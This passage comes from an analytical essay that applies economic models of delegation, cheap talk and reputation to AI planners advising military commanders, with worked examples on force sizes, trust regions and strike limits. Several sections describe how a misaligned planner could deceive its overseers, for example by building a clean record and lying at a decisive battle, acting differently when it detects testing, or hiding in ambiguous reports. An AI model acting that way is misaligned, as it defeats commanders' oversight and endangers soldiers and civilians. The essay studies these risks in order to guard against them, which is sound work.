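EB + (1 − E)eαB

Suppose a commander has time to work through one plan in five (e = 0.2), the planner finds a workable plan 95 percent of the time (E = 0.95), and the planner's preferred plan is worth 70 percent as much to her as her own (α = 0.7). She then makes 20 percent of the decisions and the planner makes 76 percent. Her right to overrule the planner matters only when both have done the work and they disagree, so it is worth eE(1 − α)B, or about 6 percent of B, the value to her of her own preferred plan. If plans arrive five times as fast and she can check only one in 25, that right is worth about 1 percent of B.

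A commander who cannot assess any plan and approves them all gets nothing from her formal authority. The planner decides, and nobody has capped its choices because nobody thought of the arrangement as delegation. *Transferable Control*, a later paper on the same theme, concerns principals who can hand over control but cannot commit themselves to doing so. It describes formal control rights as "vacuous" without the information needed to exercise them.

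Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the causes of this shift in authority, and both are common in war. According to defense officials, Maven helped hit a target in Iran about every three minutes during the first four days of strikes. Many officers shared that work, but if a planner produced options at a similar rate for a single commander, the commander would have little time to do more than approve them.

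In the model, approving the agent's favourite option is at least better than doing nothing, because that option is on average worth something to the principal, but a military plan can be much worse than no plan.

Aghion and Tirole also saw an advantage in delegation, because an agent whom nobody can overrule works harder to find good projects. It is not clear what would correspond to this in an AI planner, and the extra work may go in the wrong direction. In a model by Deimen and Szalay (2016), later published as *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, the expert chooses how much to learn about his own interests and about the decision-maker's. He learns only what serves himself if he holds the decision, but if he has to give advice, he also gathers information useful to her, since she would discount the rest. The decision-maker is better off asking for advice, which is the opposite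 of Dessein's result.

This matters for a planner that also directs reconnaissance. If its training favours attacks and it makes the decision itself, it might send drones to look for openings without checking whether the defenders are about to withdraw. If it could only advise the commander, it would have at least some reason to collect evidence that would convince them.

The company that built the planner may also have some of the real authority. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that a system that chooses the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even when managers still sign off on the decisions. He tested this partly by comparing versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after alignment training, in which a vendor adjusts a model towards values such as safety and honesty. The later version was much less able to change its recommendation when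 circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. The scenarios were management decisions, so they show that vendors can set such limits, but not which limits a military planner would have.

### Plans too complex to correct

In the battalion example, the commander can undo the bias by subtracting 1.2 if she sees the planner's preferred force, but she can't correct a whole campaign plan this way. In *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, Aybas and Callander (2024) study an adviser who knows the outcome of every possible action, while the decision-maker knows only the outcome of the status quo and how outcomes tend to change from one action to the next. They find an equilibrium in which she follows the recommendation even though she knows it is the adviser's favourite, so the outcome is the same as if the adviser had full control.

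Suppose the current plan would leave the army ten kilometres short of a river. The commander wants to stop at the river, and the planner wants to stop two kilometres short of it. The alternative plans are ordered by increasing boldness. Each one advances the army one kilometre farther than the previous plan on average, but the gain typically differs from that average by about 2.4 kilometres, so a bolder plan can easily leave the army farther back than the plan before it.

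The planner recommends the least bold plan that ends two kilometres short. If the commander accepts it, her squared error is 4. If she goes one step further, she expects to end one kilometre short, but the uncertainty of the step adds 6 to her expected squared error, for a total of 7. A smaller step wouldn't reduce her expected squared error below 4 either. She knows that some bolder plan would almost certainly take her to the river, but she doesn't know which one, so she accepts the recommendation.

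The result depends on how unpredictable the plans are. If a step typically differed from its average by only 1.4 kilometres, going one step further would give an expected squared error of 3, and she would override the planner. A planner that expected this would recommend a more timid plan, and the equilibrium would no longer hold. Aybas and Callander show that, with an unlimited line of plans, she accepts the recommendation if the bias is at most the variance of a step divided by twice its average gain. That limit is three kilometres in the first case and one in the second.

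If the line of plans is short, the planner can keep its power even with a larger bias. If no available plan gets within two kilometres of the river, the planner recommends the one that gets closest. That plan is also the best one for the commander, so changing it would make things worse. She can't tell when this is the case, which gives her more reason to leave the recommendation alone.

She still gains a great deal from the planner. On her own she would go seven steps along the line and typically miss the river by about seven kilometres, whereas with the advice she typically misses by about two. But she gets no benefit from keeping the decision. The equilibrium also requires a planner that knows exactly how every plan would turn out, and no planner in a real war knows that.

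Other models produce the same outcome in different ways. In *Accept or Reject*, where an uninformed principal can only approve or refuse a project, informative advice leads to the same decisions as delegation. An officer who receives a single finished plan to approve or reject is in much the same position. Deimen and Szalay obtain a similar result for two divisions of an organisation. The informed division honestly reports its conclusions but withholds the observations behind them, and it gets its way whichever division has formal authority.

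### If the bias is larger than she thinks

The case for delegation in the battalion example depends on the commander knowing the planner's bias, b. If she sets the cap at 8.8 battalions and the true bias is 3, her expected loss is 0.062, which is still better than having no adviser. If the true bias is 5, her expected loss is 0.137, which is much worse than having no adviser. Delegating with this cap and having no adviser give the same expected loss when the true bias is about 3.6 battalions. If the planner instead wants 1.2 battalions too few, the cap has no effect because the planner never asks for more than 8.8, and the commander needs to set a minimum of 1.2 battalions.

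He and colleagues show that a commander who knows only an upper limit on the planner's bias and wants to guard against the worst case should use the rule designed for that limit. This helps if the limit is low. But if she can rule out only biases above five battalions, the best cap for a planner with that much bias is five, which gives it no discretion. Nobody can yet determine such a limit by examining a neural network, and a planner that might be hostile is an even harder case.

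The cap also has to be enforced. Software can block any order for more than 8.8 battalions, but a planner could describe one mission as two, or start with 8.8 battalions and ask for reinforcements when it is too late to withdraw. Whoever enforces the cap would have to decide what counts as one mission, and may need the planner's own analysis to do so.

Real operations also involve several decisions. In *Strategic control and strategic communication*, Alonso (2009) studies interdependent decisions and how control over one affects what an agent will reveal about the others. Suppose the planner sets the number of battalions and the commander assigns the aircraft. If the planner wants more of both, it may exaggerate the defenders' strength to get more aircraft. The commander may therefore learn less about how many aircraft to assign than the one-decision model would suggest.

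### Responsibility under the law of war

The law of war places its duties on people. Someone has to judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and a commander can be criminally responsible for crimes by her subordinates that she should have known about and failed to prevent. A human officer she delegates to takes on duties of his own, but a planner can't, so the responsibility stays with her and the other people who build, authorise and use it.

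In the model, delegation works because she promises not to intervene, but she is legally expected to step in if an attack would be unlawful. A narrower promise could satisfy both requirements. She could agree not to change the size of a force within the cap but keep the power to stop an operation on legal grounds. This veto would do little damage as long as she didn't use it to get a smaller force.

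The conflict is also less severe for some decisions. Choosing between five battalions and six is mostly a matter of military efficiency, though a larger force may do more damage, but deciding whether to strike a particular building is a legal judgement each time.

### Accuracy and reach

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, model a principal who is unsure of both the agent's values and its abilities. They criticise earlier models for assuming she knows the agent's bias, which they consider unrealistic for AI. In their framework, she weighs the agent's misalignment against its accuracy and its reach, meaning the options and problems it can access.

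In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. She doesn't know which, so she always opens it and gains 2 on average. Bob knows more, because he first learns one of the values that is not in the box. But he also values every outcome either 4 too highly or 3 too low, with equal probability. If Alice lets him decide, she gains only 1.92, so his better information doesn't quite make up for his values. (Herrmann and colleagues make a slip in adding up Bob's score, but the verdict is the same.)

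Another example varies only reach, the set of options each agent can act on. Alice and Bob have the same values and information, but she can open only three boxes, while he can open those and two better ones. A box chosen at random from her three brings her 0.67 on average, and one from his five brings her 1.9. She would therefore do better to delegate even if he charged her a fee, which is in effect a form of misalignment, as long as it was less than 1.23 per box. A planner that can coordinate more units than any staff could manage might have this kind of advantage. Greater reach can also make delegation worse, since the extra options may include more harmful ones.

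Their main theorem is about delegating every kind of decision to the same agent. This is rational only if the principal would agree with the agent's ranking of the options once she learned its beliefs and values, which requires nearly perfect alignment. The standard is much lower for delegating one particular kind of decision, where a considerably misaligned agent can still be worth using.

The battalion example is a decision of this limited kind. The planner answers one question, its bias is 1.2 battalions, and the cap limits its choice. Even if this justifies delegating that decision, it doesn't justify letting the same planner decide whether to attack the town at all. Its bias on that question could be much larger, and there may be no middle option at which to set a cap.

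## A planner that may be loyal or hostile

A cap on the planner's force works only if the commander knows the direction and rough size of the planner's bias. If the planner is a neural network, she may know neither. She may think the planner probably shares her aims but have no idea what it would do if it didn't.

The economists Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, model this kind of doubt, with AI advisers as their main application. With a known probability, α, the adviser is aligned and truthfully reports what it believes. Otherwise it may send any message at all. The decision-maker chooses a rule for responding to messages, and she scores each rule by

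α × (expected payoff if the adviser is truthful) + (1 − α) × (lowest expected payoff that any false reporting could cause)

The commander assigns a probability α, called the alignment probability, to the planner sharing her objective. A misaligned planner in effect knows her decision rule and chooses the output that gives her the lowest payoff under it. Dworczak and Smolin use the lowest payoff because she cannot rule out any output. They do not claim that a misaligned AI would be malicious.

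### Which reports to believe

Suppose either the town is empty and the mission needs no troops, or it is strongly held and the mission needs all ten battalions. The commander thinks the two are equally likely. The planner studies the intelligence and reports a probability that the town is held. An honest planner's estimate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. With a squared-error loss function, the commander's best force is ten battalions times her probability that the town is held, so at 70 percent she sends seven.

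If she ignores the planner, she sends five battalions and her expected loss is 0.25. Believing an honest planner would reduce it to 0.167. But if she believes every report, a hostile planner will report 0 percent when it thinks the town is probably held and 100 percent when it thinks the town is probably empty. With an alignment probability of 0.75, believing every report gives her an expected loss of 0.313, which is worse than ignoring the planner.

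Her best rule is to believe reports between 36 and 64 percent, treat any higher report as 64, and treat any lower one as 36. She then sends between 3.6 and 6.4 battalions, and her expected loss is at most 0.233. Dworczak and Smolin call the range of believed reports the trust region, and they prove that every optimal rule in their model is equivalent to one of this form. If a report falls outside the region, she acts on the trusted report that would serve her best if the report she received were true. With two states, that is the nearer end of the region.

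Widening the range of reports she believes helps her if the planner is honest and hurts her if it is hostile. An honest planner seldom has an extreme estimate, while a hostile one would send the most extreme report she is willing to believe. The two effects balance at a limit of 64 percent. In about 27 percent of all missions, an honest planner reports an estimate above 64 percent, and these estimates average 82 percent. A hostile planner sends such a report whenever it thinks the town is more likely empty than held. This happens in another 12.5 percent of missions, where its true estimates average 25 percent. The town is therefore held in 64 percent of the missions with a high report.

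If a misaligned planner is hostile, the commander is therefore right to infer 64 percent from a report of 95 and act on it. The hostile planner has to spread its lies so that reports of 70 and 95 percent are equally informative. Reports inside the region come only from an honest planner, because a hostile one does more damage by reporting outside it. Unlike a cap on a planner with a known bias, this rule doesn't depend on a promise, because the commander has no reason to depart from it once the report arrives.

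With an even prior and evenly spread estimates, the region extends on each side of 50 percent by

(1 − √(1 + α − 2α²)) / (2α)

This adapts a formula from one of the paper's examples. The losses below follow from it.

| Alignment probability | Reports taken at face value | Worst-case loss with the trust region | Worst-case loss if she believes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 0.250 | 0.458 |
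| 0.6 | 45–55% | 0.247 | 0.400 |
| 0.75 | 36–64% | 0.233 | 0.313 |
| 0.9 | 24–76% | 0.203 | 0.225 |
| 0.95 | 17–83% | 0.188 | 0.196 |

The planner is hardly worth consulting when the probability that it is aligned is 0.6. At 0.75, the commander gets only a fifth of the benefit she would get from a planner certain to be honest, and at 0.9 she gets a little over half.

The region changes little if the commander fears a shortage more than a surplus. Dworczak and Smolin show that it shifts towards beliefs at which her best action is less sensitive to new information. If a shortage is three times as bad as a surplus of the same size, both of its limits rise by less than a fifth of a percentage point at an alignment probability of 0.75. The forces she sends change much more. She would send 7.5 battalions without advice, and between 6.3 and 8.4 with it.

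When the planner had a known bias of 1.2 battalions, the commander could take its small requests almost literally. But a hostile planner might ask for too few battalions to lose the battle. The commander therefore raises a request for one battalion to 3.6, cuts a request for nine to 6.4, and leaves a request for five unchanged. She cannot correct for hostility by subtracting a fixed amount, because a hostile planner overstates small needs and understates large ones.

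Dworczak and Smolin recommend that decision-makers fix such a rule in advance. In radiology, for instance, doctors would treat a model's near-certain diagnosis as strong evidence but would need corroboration before treating it as conclusive. A commander could respond to a report of 95 percent by ordering another reconnaissance flight before she sends more than 6.4 battalions. Such a rule is harder to apply to a full campaign plan, which has no single number to cut back. With many states, the trust region can have a complicated shape, and Dworczak and Smolin leave practical methods of finding it to future work.

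### How much alignment is enough

The planner always has some value if the alignment probability is above one half, provided that any information about the state would improve the commander's decision at least slightly. If there are only two states, a probability above one half is also necessary. At one half, a hostile planner can cancel out a loyal one. Suppose the planner knows whether the town is held. If a loyal planner always tells the truth and a hostile one always lies, the commander hears "held" half the time whether or not the town is held, so she learns nothing from the report.

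A hostile planner has more difficulty cancelling out a loyal one's advice when there are more possible states. Suppose the enemy has left one of four river crossings unguarded, each equally likely, and the planner knows which. To make its advice worthless, the planner would have to name each crossing a quarter of the time, whichever one was unguarded. But if the alignment probability is 0.3, it names the right crossing at least 30 percent of the time, so a commander who follows its advice does better than the 25 percent she would get by guessing.

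Dworczak and Smolin prove that the threshold always lies between one over the number of states and one half. It reaches the lower bound when the adviser can hold as many different estimates as there are states and no estimate is a combination of the others. A planner that knows the right crossing for certain meets this condition. Having more states doesn't necessarily lower the threshold. In one symmetric example in the paper, it stays at one half however many states there are.

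### Attack or hold

Many military decisions offer only two options, such as attacking or holding. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p. Success is worth 1 to the commander, failure is worth −L, and holding is worth 0. The planner knows whether the attack will succeed. Without advice, the commander would hold, because the expected loss from failure, (1 − p)L, is greater than the expected gain from success, p.

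If she follows an honest planner, she attacks only when the attack will succeed and gains p on average. If she follows a hostile one, she attacks only when it will fail and loses (1 − p)L. Following the planner therefore beats holding only if αp is greater than (1 − α)(1 − p)L, which means that

α > (1 − p)L / (p + (1 − p)L)

If the odds are even and a failure does three times as much harm as a success does good, then p = 0.5 and L = 3, so the threshold is 1.5/2, or 0.75. By following the planner, she gains at least 0.3 on average when the alignment probability is 0.9, but could lose 0.3 on average when it is 0.6.

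This agrees with the paper's general result for two actions. Dworczak and Smolin calculate two totals, the expected gains from acting when it is right and the expected losses from acting when it is wrong. The threshold is the larger total divided by the sum of the two, here 1.5/(0.5 + 1.5). The formula also covers a commander who would otherwise attack, because it uses whichever total is larger. If p = 0.9 and L = 3, the totals are 0.9 and 0.3 and the threshold is again 0.75, but the main danger is now that a hostile planner will talk her out of a good attack.

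The threshold is lowest, at one half, when the two totals are equal, so she has no preference between attacking and holding. With L = 3, that happens at p = 0.75, and the threshold rises to 0.92 for an attack that is unlikely to succeed, with p = 0.2.

The planner in this example is never mistaken. A less accurate planner would have to be more likely to be loyal for its advice to be worth following. Suppose half of all attacks would succeed, and the planner could only sort them into those with an 80 percent chance of success and those with a 20 percent chance. The totals would be 0.1 and 1.1, and the threshold would rise from 0.75 to 0.92.

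Any false report that persuades the commander to attack does the same damage, however confidently it is stated, so a trust region that covers only moderate reports doesn't help here. If she has no information of her own, she should therefore trust all the planner's reports or none of them, except when α exactly equals the threshold.

Her own information can make a less trustworthy planner useful. Suppose the alignment probability is 0.7, which is too low for her to follow the planner in the original example, but she also has scouts who are right 80 percent of the time, independently of the planner. She gains 0.1 on average if she attacks whenever the scouts recommend it, and at least 0.19 if she attacks only when the planner recommends it too. Dworczak and Smolin add that in their framework she should never tell the AI what she knows. This is awkward for armed forces, which are building systems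 that combine all their intelligence in one place.

### Choosing what the planner knows and how often it may strike

The commander could limit the planner instead of limiting her own response. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) study a designer who chooses how informative an AI's inputs may be and how often it may act, then leaves the individual decisions to the AI. Their main example is a medical treatment that helps some patients and harms others. The designer knows the success rate in each group of patients, but not how the extra data given to the AI relate to success.

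Their numbers for one group fit a strike campaign. Suppose a region has 36 suspected missile sites, 16 real and 20 decoys. Hitting a real site is worth 1, and hitting a decoy is worth −1. Without the planner, the commander would strike nothing, because striking every site would give her −4.

If she gives the planner unrestricted data and orders exactly 16 strikes, a loyal planner could hit all 16 real sites, for +16, and a hostile one could hit 16 decoys, for −16. Fixing the number limits the damage slightly, since a hostile planner free to choose how many sites to strike could hit all 20 decoys. But ordering only eight strikes would reduce the possible gain and the possible loss equally, to +8 and −8.

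Limiting the planner's inputs does improve the arrangement. Suppose six of the real sites give off a radar signal that no decoy can imitate. The other 30 sites are silent, and ten of them are real. If the planner sees only which sites are emitting and has six strikes, a loyal planner hits the six emitters, for +6. A hostile one hits six silent sites, two of them real on average, for −2. A commander who puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case and 3/8 on the best values this arrangement at +1, and the one with 16 strikes at −4. Fudenberg and Liang prove that these limits are the best for her.

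The commander limits the data so that it can prove a site is real but not that it is a decoy, because a hostile planner could use proof that a site is a decoy to target it. If most of the sites were real, she would strike them all by default and use the planner to choose which to spare. She would then reverse the limits, so that the data could prove a site is a decoy but not that it is real, because a hostile planner could use proof that a site is real to spare it.

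How tight the limits should be depends on η, her weight on the worst case. If the share of real sites, p, is below one half, the planner should not be able to pick out any set of sites in which the share of real ones is less than

1 − √((1 − p) / 2η)

Here p is 16/36 and η is 5/8, so the minimum is one third, the share among the silent sites. For weights below about 0.28, the formula gives a negative number, so she should not limit the data at all. At a weight of 0.75, she should allow only about three strikes. At 0.9 or above, she should stop using the planner. This weight is not quite the probability that the planner is hostile, because the worst case also assumes that the unknown link between data and targets is as unfavourable as the limits allow.

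For any given inputs, the results worth considering lie on a straight line between two points, which Fudenberg and Liang call distrust and reliance. At the distrust point, the commander treats every site alike, so the best and worst results are both zero in this example. At the reliance point, the planner picks the targets, and the number of strikes is the one that gives a loyal planner the most scope. The best and worst results there are +16 and −16 with unrestricted inputs, and +6 and −2 with the radar data. Because the line is straight, a commander who puts a fixed weight on the worst case will normally prefer one end to anything in between.

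With several regions, she can rely on the planner in some and not in others. If right and wrong strikes matter equally, she should rely on it first where the share of real sites is closest to one half. Suppose the shares in three regions are 44, 70 and 10 percent, which are the success rates in the paper's three age groups. She relies on the planner in all three if her weight on the worst case is below 0.56. As that weight rises, she stops relying on it in the 10 percent region at 0.56, in the 70 percent region at 0.71 and in the 44 percent region at 0.9. Where only a tenth of the sites are real, no limit on the data can stop a hostile planner from choosing targets that are 90 percent decoys.

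If the wrong sites are homes, a mistake does far more harm than a hit does good. If each mistake subtracts 3, the six strikes would total between −10 and +6, and the commander should accept that arrangement only if her weight on the worst case is below 0.375. The point around which she ranks the regions would also move from 50 to 75 percent.

A fixed number of strikes would require a loyal planner to use all six even if only four sites were emitting. The proof assumes an exact number, but in this example a maximum gives the same best and worst results without requiring anyone to strike a doubtful site.

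Limiting the data is harder. Fudenberg and Liang assume the designer can choose the limits freely, and leave open how she could derive them from a real dataset. A planner might also recognise decoys from information that nobody meant to give it, such as the terrain around each site.

Checking the planner's claims against known totals is a weaker safeguard. In an earlier version of the paper, *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang 2025), the AI reports probabilities and the designer acts on them. Suppose the commander knows that 40 of 100 sites are real. A hostile planner reports that two-thirds of the sites in a group of 60 are real and that none of the other 40 are. This matches the known total, so she strikes all 60, but the real sites are the other 40. If she had fixed the number of strikes at 40, the planner could still have misdirected all of them, but she would have made 20 fewer.

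### Whether hostility is too pessimistic

The 0.75 threshold in the attack example is calculated for a misaligned planner that recommends an attack exactly when it will fail. Other kinds of misalignment do less harm. The figures below are for the same example, with p = 0.5 and L = 3.

| What a misaligned planner does | Average result of following it | Alignment probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends attacking only when the attack will fail | −1.5 | 0.75 |
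| Always recommends attacking | −1.0 | 0.67 |
| Recommends at random | −0.5 | 0.50 |
| Always recommends holding | 0 | any above zero |

A planner scored only on victories, with no penalty for failed attacks, would probably resemble the second row more than the first. A commander who insists on 0.75 would therefore reject some planners that would help her. Herrmann and colleagues avoid this by averaging over the agent's possible values instead of assuming the worst.

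But a commander can use the lower thresholds only if she knows what kind of misalignment to expect. She may also have reason to discount extreme reports when the planner is not hostile. Dworczak and Smolin point to a model of public opinion by Alonso and Padró i Miquel in which two interested parties can tamper with the news, one to push beliefs up and the other down. Citizens take moderate messages at face value and treat extreme ones as the nearest believable message. A commander who knew that her planner was biased but not in which direction would be in a similar position.

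In war, a real enemy could also control the planner. Dworczak and Smolin note that their assumption could be literally true if an adversary intercepted and altered messages between two allies. An enemy who had gained access to the planner's data or software would want it to recommend the attacks that will fail. The first row of the table fits that threat, although an enemy who wanted to stay hidden might hold back for a while.

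The worst-case calculation can understate the risk because it averages over a loyal and a hostile planner, and an army might use the same planner on ten fronts. In the attack example with an alignment probability of 0.9, the average gain is at least 0.3 per front. But there is a 90 percent chance that the planner is loyal on all ten fronts and a 10 percent chance that it is hostile on all ten, in which case the army could lose an average of 1.5 per front. A commander who could not survive that loss should demand a higher alignment probability than the formula gives.

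### Where an alignment probability could come from

Both papers take their central number as given. Dworczak and Smolin assume that the decision-maker knows α, and in Fudenberg and Liang's model η is a matter of preference. Nobody has a method for measuring the probability that a planner is aligned, and that probability might differ between a supply problem and a decisive battle.

Developers' reports on their own models help only a little in estimating how likely a planner is to be aligned. Fudenberg and Liang cite work from 2024 and 2025, some of it by Anthropic and OpenAI, on models that complied selectively with their training objectives or exploited flaws in their rewards. Such findings make it hard to defend an alignment probability of 1, but the rate of misbehaviour in a laboratory is not the probability that a planner will mislead a commander. A test that found no misbehaviour would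 not prove alignment either, because the model may have recognised that it was being tested.

A commander can still work out how probable alignment must be before she acts on the planner's advice. In the attack example at even odds, the required probability is 0.5 if the loss from failure equals the gain from success, 0.9 if the loss is nine times the gain, and 0.99 if it is 99 times the gain. She may be able to judge whether the evidence supports the planner being more likely loyal than not, but it is difficult to see what evidence available in 2026 could support 99 percent.

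## Judging the planner by its record or by a second planner

A commander who needs to be 90 percent sure of a planner's loyalty could watch how its advice turns out over several missions, or ask a second planner and compare the answers. Economists have studied both methods, and each works only under conditions that a military planner may not meet.

### A clean record before a decisive battle

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models an adviser whose motives the decision-maker does not know. The adviser becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. A hostile adviser therefore has a reason to do the same until it can gain more by using its reputation to deceive the decision-maker.

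A simplified version has two missions. On each, the enemy has mined one of two roads, with equal probability, and the planner knows which. If the commander takes the mined road, she loses 1 on the first mission and K on the second. A loyal planner always names the safe road, while a hostile one tries to maximize her losses. She initially believes the planner is more likely to be loyal than hostile, and after the first mission she learns whether it told the truth.

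She follows its advice on the first mission, because the advice is more likely to be right than wrong. If a hostile planner lies at this point, she loses 1, ignores it from then on, and loses K/2 on average by guessing on the second mission. If it tells the truth first and lies second, she loses nothing and then K. A hostile planner therefore does better to wait if K is greater than 1 + K/2, which means that

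K > 2

Above that limit, loyal and hostile planners give the same advice on the first mission, so a commander who was 75 percent sure that her planner was loyal is still 75 percent sure afterwards. Below the limit, a hostile planner lies on the first mission, and the commander learns from the result whether her planner is loyal.

If she can split her force between the roads, the limit depends on how much she trusts the planner. If her loss is the square of the share she sends down the mined road, a hostile planner is sure to wait once K exceeds 3.2 when her initial trust is 75 percent, or 1.8 when it is 90 percent. Waiting is more attractive when she trusts the planner more, because the later lie then does more damage.

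A longer trial helps expose a hostile planner. If n small missions precede the decisive battle, each with a stake of 1 and no hedging, the planner waits for the battle only if the battle's stake, K, is greater than n + 1. Twenty small missions would therefore expose the planner unless the battle mattered more than 21 times as much as each mission. Exercises with nothing at stake don't count towards n.

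The commander can also choose how fast the stakes rise. If four missions have stakes of 1, 2, 4 and 8, she loses 8 on average to a hostile planner, whichever mission it picks for its first lie. If the stakes are 1, 1, 1 and 12, the same total, the planner waits for the last mission and she loses 12. For any given total, doubling the stakes each time minimizes her worst-case loss. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, find a similar pattern in the reverse situation, where the adviser is honest but the decision-maker's motives are in doubt. If the possible conflict is large and the decision-maker's initial reputation is poor, the best equilibrium for everyone has stakes that start small and grow. In a war, though, the commander has limited control over the stakes because the enemy also influences which battle comes next.

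People use the waiting tactic in experiments, and other people fall for it. Ettinger and Jehiel (2021), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, paired senders and receivers for twenty rounds, the fifth of which counted five or ten times as much as any other. In the basic version, 20 percent of the senders were computers that always told the truth, and the rest were people who earned money by misleading the receiver. Receivers learned after each round whether the message had been true. Roughly a quarter of the human senders told the truth four times and then lied in the fifth round. This paid better than the other strategies the human senders tried, and most receivers who had heard no lie before the fifth round showed no caution in it.

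Ettinger and Jehiel think that many receivers reasoned too coarsely. The receivers knew that human senders lied about half the time overall. If they applied that rate to each round separately, four true messages would have raised the probability that the sender was a computer from 20 to 80 percent. But 28 percent of the human senders in the basic version, or 22 percent of all senders, waited until the fifth round to tell their first lie. The senders who had told the truth four times therefore included at least one such liar for every computer.

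An AI planner could produce the same record without a long-term scheme if it behaved differently on inputs that look routine than on inputs that look decisive. A good trial record has the same weakness if the planner can tell that it is being tested.

### Lies that never come to light

The two-road example assumes that every lie is discovered. If a lie is discovered only with probability q, a hostile planner delays lying until the second mission only if K exceeds 2/q. If one lie in ten is discovered, the second mission must matter more than 20 times as much as the first for the planner to wait. Otherwise the planner lies on both, and a first mission with no discovered lie raises the commander's trust only from 75 to 77 percent.

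With a pure credence good, q is zero, so a hostile planner lies every time and its record stays as clean as a loyal one's. The record is just as uninformative when every lie comes to light and K exceeds 2, but in that case the hostile planner at least gives good advice on the small mission.

Requests for troops fall somewhere in between, because a failed attack can show that the planner asked for too few, but a victory seldom shows that the planner asked for too many.

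More reports on the same question can't replace a check against the facts. Cheng and Hsiaw (2023) prove in *Bayesian Doublespeak* that even an endless series of messages may not reveal the truth if the sender might be hostile. Suppose the planner reads one enemy signal a day about whether a town is held, and each signal is right 75 percent of the time. A loyal planner passes the signals on, and a hostile one reverses them. After several months, three-quarters of its reports say "held". Either the town is held and the planner is loyal, or the town is empty and the planner is hostile, and further reports will fit both explanations equally well.

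If she began with a probability λ that the planner is loyal and ω that the town is held, she ends with a probability that it is held of

λω / (λω + (1 − λ)(1 − ω))

With λ at 75 percent and ω at 50, this comes to 75 percent, the same as after a single report from a planner that knew the answer. If she had initially thought there was only a 20 percent chance that the town was held, it comes to 43 percent. Her trust in the planner drops from 75 percent to the same 43 percent, because under the two explanations the planner is loyal only if the town is held. A loyal planner therefore loses credibility when it accurately reports surprising news.

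A planner that simply wants an attack can hide in a similar way. It reports "empty" on three-quarters of the days and "held" on the rest, regardless of its signals, so it looks like a loyal planner watching an empty town. Cheng and Hsiaw show that letting receivers check the facts at a cost does not solve the problem, because they check too rarely to change the sender's behaviour. A sender who cares about its reputation may deceive less, but in some cases it conveys no information.

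### Honest advisers who protect their reputation

Concern for reputation can also distort the advice of an adviser who shares the decision-maker's aims. In Stephen Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001), such an adviser avoids saying what a biased one would say.

The earlier choice between attacking and holding illustrates this. An attack is equally likely to succeed or fail, and failure does three times as much harm as success does good. The commander is 75 percent sure that the planner is loyal. A loyal planner recommends an attack half the time, while a disloyal one always does. Her trust drops to 60 percent when she hears "attack" and rises to 100 percent when she hears "hold". Suppose that the outcome doesn't show whether the planner was right, so she takes this revised trust into the next mission.

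If a planner might always recommend attacking, she will follow it only when she is at least two-thirds sure it is loyal. A loyal planner that truthfully recommends an attack therefore loses its influence on the next mission. If that mission matters K times as much, telling the truth gains 1 now and nothing later, while recommending "hold" gains nothing now and K/2 later. Once K exceeds 2, even a planner whose interests match hers exactly will advise her to hold when an attack would have succeeded.

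The damage is smaller if the slanted planner also looks ahead and sometimes says "hold" to win trust, because "attack" is then weaker evidence of a slant. In Morris's model the biased adviser does look ahead, and early advice can still become worthless when reputation matters enough. An AI planner would look ahead in this way only if its training rewarded keeping the commander's trust. Developers could create that motive by accident if they scored a planner by how often officers accepted its recommendations.

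Advisers who change their minds face a related problem. In *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't*, Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026) ran an experiment in which an adviser repeatedly drew balls from a hidden pot that was either mostly blue or mostly red, and recommended a colour to a guesser. Some advisers earned money for correct guesses, and others for guesses of one colour. The pot stayed the same, so an honest adviser might have to revise early advice as draws accumulated.

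In theory, guessers without draws of their own should always have followed the advice, but they did so only about 75 percent of the time. They followed it less when the adviser had changed the recommendation, which could suggest ignorance, or had repeated it many times, which could suggest bias. An adviser who wanted people to comply might therefore delay a justified revision, although the finding covers only how listeners react and does not show that honest advisers delay.

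Guessers were more willing to follow automated advisers and penalized them less for revising or repeating their advice. Smaller penalties would make it easier for a planner to correct itself, but would also protect a slanted planner that never changes its recommendation. Guessers who had their own draws made no fewer correct guesses, and those draws helped them reject bad advice, as the commander's scouts did in the attack example.

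### A second planner for a single question

A second planner seems to let the commander check the first without waiting for results. Suppose both planners know how many battalions the mission needs, but one wants to send 1.2 too many and the other 1.2 too few. They report at the same time, and if their figures agree, the commander sends that number.

If the planners disagree, with one saying 6.2 battalions and the other 5, she can't tell which is lying. A compromise of 5.6 would reward the liar, because it is closer than the true figure to what the liar wants. To deter both lies, she has to send at least 7.4 battalions or at most 3.8, both outside the range of the two reports. Under that threat, neither planner gains by lying alone, and she learns the exact need. Wolitzky calls this kind of arrangement "shooting the senders". When the planners' biases run in opposite directions, it works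 in this example as long as the biases add up to no more than five battalions.

This arrangement is fragile. If the planners sometimes make honest mistakes, a disagreement between 5 and 6.2 probably comes from such a mistake, and the commander will want to send something in between. Once the planners expect that compromise, they are no longer deterred from misreporting.

When both planners want too many troops, she cannot keep them honest just by taking the lower figure. Neither gains by exaggerating if the other tells the truth. But if there is even a small chance that the other has mistakenly reported far too high a figure, exaggerating might bring more troops and otherwise changes nothing, so both exaggerate. Wolitzky cites a proof by the economist Marco Battaglini that, when the biases are large enough, full honesty on a single question breaks down if small errors of this kind are possible.

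In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Krishna and Morgan studied advisers who speak in turn. They found that consulting two experts biased in the same direction is never better than consulting the less biased one alone, but that a second expert with the opposite bias helps. One round of advice still doesn't reveal everything, though a further round that allows rebuttal can. The direction of bias matters because a planner that wants more troops has little reason to object when another planner exaggerates how many are needed, whereas a planner that wants fewer has a reason to object.

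In an experiment by Minozzi and Woon (2019), decision-makers who heard advisers in sequence did no better with two than with one, whether the advisers' biases were aligned or opposed. The advisers exaggerated, and the decision-makers recognised this and adjusted. They learned more from one adviser than the theory predicts, and about the same amount from two. A second opinion may therefore add little for a commander who already knows how much her planner exaggerates, but the experiment does not cover a commander who doesn't know.

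### Two fronts and two planners

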